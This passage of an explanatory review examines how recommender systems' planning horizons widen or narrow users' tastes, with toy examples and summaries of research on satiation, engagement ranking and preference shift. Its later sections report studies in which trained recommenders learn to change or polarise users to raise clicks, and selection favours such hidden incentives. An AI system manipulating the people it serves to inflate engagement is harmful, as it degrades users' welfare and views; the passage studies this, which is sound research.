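Engagement ranking therefore showed people political tweets they wanted less than those in a chronological feed. In earlier experiments at Twitter, engagement ranking had also increased the time people spent on the service.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20 collected for each person, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed. But partisanship fell mainly because the feed included fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility fell mainly because it included fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

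Suppose a reader's feed has four political tweets from her own side, three from moderates and three from the other side, but she prefers a feed with five from her side, four from moderates and one from the other side. Switching to the feed she prefers makes her more satisfied but reduces the effective number of political groups she hears from, from about 3.0 to 2.6.

This part of the study was exploratory, and its small pool of tweets limits the conclusions it supports. Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of them for engagement, so people may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties between tweets that a person had rated equally by using the tweets' hostility toward opponents. This greatly reduced that hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

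The effect may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined people's own groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by engagement increased it.

### Do satisfaction and breadth move together?

Satisfaction and variety can increase together, but increasing one doesn't reliably increase the other. Google's discovery and entropy rewards each raised both enjoyment and the number of topics people consumed. Because those systems rewarded variety directly, their results are evidence that well-chosen variety can please people, but not that a system trained only to please people would give them more variety.

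To find out, a platform would need to train on satisfaction alone and compare how users in each group divided their time among topics. Neither Google's survey experiment nor Meta's published tests include this comparison. The Twitter study comes closest, and the feed that people preferred in it contained fewer opposing political views. A recommender trained on satisfaction might still broaden people's interests in hobbies or music, where they may have less reason to avoid the unfamiliar.

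## When planning ahead widens tastes and when it narrows them

A recommender that plans ahead can widen or narrow what a person consumes, depending on how her enjoyment of a genre changes as she hears more of it. The recommender gains by varying what it offers if she tires of the genre, but it may gain by offering little else if she comes to like it more.

Three small examples show the difference. In each, a recommender makes five picks for one listener, and each pick produces some engagement. A one-step chooser always makes the pick that produces the most engagement immediately. A planner is given how each pick will change engagement with later picks, and it chooses the sequence with the highest total.

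- Boredom: her favourite genre earns 0.9 after a rest and 0.65 as a repeat. A second genre earns 0.6 after a rest and 0.35 as a repeat.
- Discovery: a genre she knows earns 0.6 every time. A new genre earns 0.2 the first time and 0.9 from then on.
- Habit: a varied mix earns 0.6 every time. A single genre earns 0.5 at first and 0.2 more with each repeat.

| Example | One-step chooser | Planner | Effect of planning on breadth |
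|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Favourite every time: 0.9 + 4 × 0.65 = 3.5 | Alternates: 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9 | Wider |
| Discovery | Known genre every time: 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | New genre every time: 0.2 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.8 | None, though her taste moves |
| Habit | Varied mix every time: 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 | Single genre every time: 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.3 = 4.5 | Narrower |

### Tiring of a favourite

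After playing the favourite once, the one-step chooser plays it again because it is now worth 0.65 and the alternative is worth 0.6. Resting the favourite would lose 0.05 now but gain 0.25 at the next pick, so looking one pick further ahead is enough to make variety the better choice.

Psychologists call this kind of boredom satiation. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built it into a bandit. Each item has a satiation level s, which rises when the system shows the item and fades when it doesn't:

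sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁)

Here u is 1 if the system showed the item at the previous step and 0 if not, and γ is the share of satiation that carries over. The item then earns b − λsₜ, where b is its appeal when fresh and λ is how much satiation spoils it. (The full model also adds random noise to s.)

With γ and λ both at 0.5, a favourite with b = 0.9 earns 0.65 on its second play in a row, as in the example above. A third play in a row earns only 0.525, and skipping it for one pick restores only part of the loss. Under these rules, three recommenders would do as follows over five picks.

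| Recommender | Picks (F = favourite, O = other) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores satiation | F F F F F | 2.97 |
| Tracks satiation, looks one step ahead | F F O F F | 3.42 |
| Tracks satiation, plans all five steps | F O F O F | 3.49 |

Most of the gain, and the first move toward variety, comes from accounting for the listener's boredom. Planning ahead adds a little more gain and variety. But Liu and colleagues prove that it adds nothing when all items are equally appealing and people tire of them at the same rate. In that case, a recommender that tracks satiation and looks only one step ahead already achieves the best possible result by cycling through every item in turn.

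Even when planning helps, it may change only the order in which items are shown. In one of the paper's examples, both the one-step chooser and a better schedule show one item once and the favourite at every other step. The better schedule shows the first item one step earlier, which creates a break from the favourite before its last appearance.

Full planning also takes a lot of computation, because ten items and 100 recommendations allow 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Liu and colleagues therefore plan in blocks. They prove that if each block is about as long as the square root of the total number of recommendations, here ten, the reward lost grows no faster than that square root. The system must also learn how fast satiation builds and fades, so their algorithm starts by showing each item repeatedly, which bores users.

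### Acquiring a new taste

In the discovery example, the planner gives up 0.4 at the first pick to gain 0.3 at every later one. Switching is better only if it plans at least three picks ahead. Over two picks, switching yields a total of 1.1 and staying yields 1.2.

Once the listener likes the new genre, the planner never recommends the old one again. Her effective number of genres is 1 with either recommender, although she enjoys herself more with the planner. Breadth and welfare do not always rise together in other models either. Aridor and colleagues found that more varied consumption did not always leave their simulated users better off.

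In "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (Journal of Cultural Economics, 2026), Samsun Knight, a marketing scholar at the University of Toronto, considers discovery and boredom together. Knight's summary, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, describes enjoyment as an inverted U, in which the first encounters with a style build appreciation and too many make it stale. Knight's main example is hip-hop. Black radio stations in the United States were reluctant to play it for years, and Knight suggests that a recommender testing it on disco listeners in 1978 would have measured low engagement and dropped it.

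In the model, a platform can go wrong in two ways. First, it may understand perfectly that tastes develop but judge results over weeks when appreciation takes years, so it never sees the benefit of developing them. Second, it may misread the causes of engagement, treating engagement as a measure of quality and overlooking how its own past recommendations affect how familiar each style is. Its predictions can then be extremely accurate even though it serves listeners badly, because it never makes the recommendations that would prove it wrong.

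Knight checked the mathematics with 1,000 simulated trials. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the mistaken platform's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. The platform can also end up "straddling" two poor options, showing a good item so often that people get sick of it and a bad one just often enough to confirm that it is bad. It never finds out that people would enjoy the good item again after a break.

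A long horizon does widen consumption when both effects are present. Suppose the new genre earns 0.2 the first time and then, like the favourite in the boredom example, 0.9 after a rest and 0.65 as a repeat. The known genre earns 0.6 after a rest and 0.35 as a repeat. Over five plays, the one-step chooser sticks with the known genre and earns 2.0. The planner alternates, starting with the new genre, and earns 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.2. The listener acquires a taste for the new genre and keeps listening to the known one, because each gives her a break from the other.

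#### Does it help to be wrong?

Knight finds that a moderately inaccurate recommender can serve listeners better than a precise one, because its errors lead it to recommend overplayed items less often and unfamiliar ones more often. With too much error, the loss of information outweighs the benefit of variety.

The three examples suggest how far this result extends. In the discovery example, one accidental play of the new genre shows the one-step chooser that the genre now earns 0.9. In the boredom example, an accidental play of the other genre refreshes the favourite. But in the habit example, one accidental play of the single genre raises its earnings from 0.5 to 0.7, above the 0.6 of the varied mix, so the one-step chooser then plays nothing else. A little noise also sped up degeneration in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues described earlier, where users never tired of anything.

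Knight's case for inaccuracy depends on satiation. If habits strengthen without limit, random errors can cause a short-sighted system to start narrowing users' tastes when it otherwise would not have.

### Growing habits and mixed wishes

In the habit example, planning raises engagement from 3.0 to 4.5, but whether the listener benefits depends on what the extra engagement represents. Someone who is learning to appreciate opera may get more from each performance. If instead each play of the single genre is always worth 0.5 to the listener and only its pull increases, the value she gets falls from 3.0 with the mix to 2.5, while the logs show the same 50% rise in engagement.

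Kleinberg and colleagues analyse this ambiguity in the model of impulsive and reflective selves. In the earlier example, a session gained 1 in value for each item the reflective self wanted and lost 1 for each item added on impulse. A platform could lengthen a six-item session to nine items in two ways.

| Change | Items wanted | Items added by impulse | Session length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
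| Starting point | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More tempting content | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Content she wants more of | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the first kind of content to crisps and the second to salad. A host who refills whichever bowl empties fastest can't tell them apart. They describe a platform's possible content as a "manifold", a surface along which the platform moves as it adjusts its recommendations. In some directions engagement and welfare rise together, and in others one rises while the other falls. A platform can't tell from session lengths alone which kind of direction it is moving in, but the paper shows how it could infer this from a small amount of other data.

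The model explains why a planner might mistake a habit for a benefit, but it doesn't show that such a planner would narrow anyone's tastes, because it has no genres and a user's impulses don't strengthen with repetition.

### When it pays to change the user

In the discovery and habit examples, the planner accepts a worse result now because the recommendation will turn the listener into someone who engages more. Several researchers have argued that this gives a long-horizon recommender an incentive to manipulate people.

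#### Incentives that selection can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system that predicts clicks and can become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Making users more predictable may involve changing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. The paper calls any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data "auto-induced distributional shift".

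A one-step learner should not seek such a shift, since the benefit comes later. To test this, the researchers devised a game in which cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Cooperating forever earns 0 per round and defecting forever earns −0.5, but a learner trained to maximize only the present round's score should always defect. Ordinary one-step training almost always produced defection.

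Adding population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the result. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although each one was still trained only on the present round. Learners that had happened to cooperate were doing better by the time they were compared, so the selection step kept them.

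The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Showing a story increased a user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests matched the top story became more likely to return. Across 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The mix typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more drift only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the opportunity.

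One proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

The finding matters for companies that think their recommenders don't plan ahead. If a company repeatedly keeps whichever version wins a live test lasting, for example, two months, it can favour versions that change people's tastes over that period, even if nobody trained them to do so.

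#### Polarising first, pleasing later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a planner that makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

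The planner learned a strategy with three stages. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing her reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, articles they liked. It used the same strategy on types of user not encountered in training.

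Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. If showing her eight right-wing articles first raises her click rate on left-wing ones to 75%, the total is 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3. If it raises the rate only to 50%, the total is 11.8, and the planner would do better to show her only left-wing articles.

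This example also shows a problem with measuring breadth by what a system recommends. The effective number of sources in her feed rises from 1 to about 1.8, which would count as an improvement, even though she becomes more polarised, with her preference for left-wing over right-wing articles growing from 4:1 to more than 7:1.

The planner gained little from this. A crude alternative, which chose at random for ten recommendations and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this small gain more worrying, because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one earned nearly as much.

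But their formal definition of tampering is very broad. A recommender exploits user tampering if it ever recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. All three planners in the five-pick examples meet this definition, because without that effect the first would play the favourite every time, the second would avoid the new genre and the third would keep the varied mix. The definition identifies planners that use their influence on preferences, but it doesn't distinguish a patient introduction to jazz from deliberate polarisation.

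#### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to make that distinction. They judge each item a user chooses against three sets of preferences: those she has at that moment, those she had at the start, and those she would have developed with random recommendations. They call the last set "natural" and use it as a rough stand-in for her preferences without a recommender. A system that changes a user's preferences and satisfies only the new ones will score well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

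In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle. Users start close together, and they are easier to engage in some regions than in others because their choices there are more predictable. The table shows average totals for a one-step system, a planner, and a planner trained to maximise all three measures equally.

| How the chosen items score | One-step | Planner | Penalised planner |
|---|---|---|---|
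| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planner moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The one-step system did the same to a lesser degree, so a short horizon only partly prevented this. The penalised planner kept preferences much closer to both reference points.

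Engagement of 5.28 is 30% below the ordinary planner's 7.49 and 8% below the one-step system's 5.71, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in daily users as significant, so a commercial platform is unlikely to accept such a large loss of engagement voluntarily.

A penalty on changed preferences doesn't protect breadth either. Suppose the five-pick planners maximise engagement plus the value of the same picks by the listener's initial preferences. In the discovery example, switching scores 3.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 4.8, while staying scores 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0, so the penalty blocks a change she would have enjoyed. In the habit example, narrowing scores 4.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 7.0 against 6.0 for the mix, so the planner still narrows. Her initial preferences barely distinguished the single genre from the mix, so the penalty has little effect.

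Using "natural" preferences instead would allow the discovery, because random recommendations would soon have introduced her to the new genre too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe changes will leave out some harmless ones, and warn against a system that tries to keep people exactly as they were.

### Do the simulated users decide the result?

Simulated users behave as their designers specify. If a designer decides that opposing articles polarise people, a capable planner will polarise them, and the result may seem to show only what the designer assumed. The researchers concede much of this. Krueger and colleagues say that shifts occur in their news simulation "by construction". Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that real settings may not be like this. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their own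 simulation highly abstracted. A single assumed number can also change the result. In the rough calculation above, polarising the left-wing user is worthwhile if the final click rate is 75% but not if it is 50%.

The best reply is that these papers test algorithms rather than people. In the news simulation, every learner faced users whose interests could shift, and those interests shifted more under population-based training. The assumption that tastes can change doesn't by itself explain this difference, because it was the same for every learner. Likewise, Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't instruct their planner to polarise users. It learned that strategy from clicks alone, without an explicit model of opinions.

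Carroll and colleagues also tested a method that relies less on assumptions. They trained a neural network on simulated histories of what users saw and chose, without building in how preferences change. A penalised planner trained against this learned model scored 15.52 on the true sum of the three measures, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised planner's score as 7.17, but it still ranked the two planners correctly. A platform could fit the same kind of model to its real logs, though it would still have to assume how preferences lead to choices.

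The simulations therefore give good reason to think that a planner will exploit a strong, fast and learnable influence on taste, but they can't establish that real recommenders have such an influence. YouTube's 2019 recommender had a horizon of a few hours, which left little time to benefit from a change in taste. Longer horizons bring more noise, which hid the effect of podcast recommendations on Spotify users' total listening over two months. The same noise would make it hard for a learning algorithm to detect that it had changed someone's interests. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

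### Evidence from real tastes

Of the three patterns, boredom has the most support. Liu and colleagues cite research since the 1960s showing that price, promotion and product design did not fully explain why shoppers kept switching brands. Psychologists have also found that people enjoy the same thing less with repeated exposure. This evidence mostly concerns particular products, and a person may tire of a song long before she tires of its genre.

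A varied feed could still backfire if it encourages people to keep swiping. Tubefilter's *Research shows that the cure for boredom is to watch rather than swipe* (2024) describes experiments at the University of Toronto Scarborough in which switching between videos, or skipping around within one, made people more bored and less satisfied, even when they chose YouTube videos that interested them. The experiments tested interrupted viewing, so they don't contradict a model in which someone finishes a football video and then watches one about cooking.

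There is clearer evidence that recommendations lead people to new items than that they change tastes lastingly. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports tests of GLIDE, Spotify's generative podcast recommender. Listening outside people's usual habits rose by up to 5.4%, and discovery of shows they hadn't played before rose by up to 14.3%. Spotify's earlier long-term ranking increased the number of people who kept playing a newly found show, which is closer to an acquired taste. The six-week rise in topic entropy under Google's discovery reward also fits the pattern, but heavier use may partly explain it.

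People can also take up something new because they have learned what it is like, even if their tastes haven't changed. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment on the film site MovieLens that randomised recommendations within each person's set of films and collected people's expectations of films they hadn't seen. This helps separate the effect of bringing a film to someone's attention from the effect of telling them they would like it. A planner that supplies such information can widen what users consume without changing their tastes.

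Knight's model predicts that services optimising for short-term engagement will recommend a narrower range and bore people faster than human curators do. Nobody has tested this directly. Knight used no listener data, and a full test would take years. In the meantime, researchers could compare algorithmic playlists with curated ones, or use streaming records to check whether listeners got bored faster after a service introduced precise targeting.

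An experiment at Netflix complicates the idea that accuracy narrows consumption. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that, among 8.5 million users, better recommendations moved plays from a few very popular titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, and engagement rose. The paper attributes the shift to a better system learning more from limited data and so relying less on overall popularity. These results describe the range of titles watched across all users, while Knight is concerned with one person's tastes over years, so both could be right. A more accurate service could send each viewer to a different niche and then keep her there until she tires of it.

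There is less evidence that recommendations create narrow habits. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier. This suggests that people use these services more than is good for them, but it concerns total time rather than the range of what they watch. Return visits are ambiguous evidence because people may come back out of compulsion or because they value the service. Most effects of Spotify's 2019 podcast test shrank soon after it ended, which suggests that habits don't form quickly, though two weeks is a short time to form one.

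Google's 2019 test of SlateQ on YouTube lengthened the ranker's planning horizon and changed little else, so it could have shown how the horizon itself affects variety, but the published results don't cover that.
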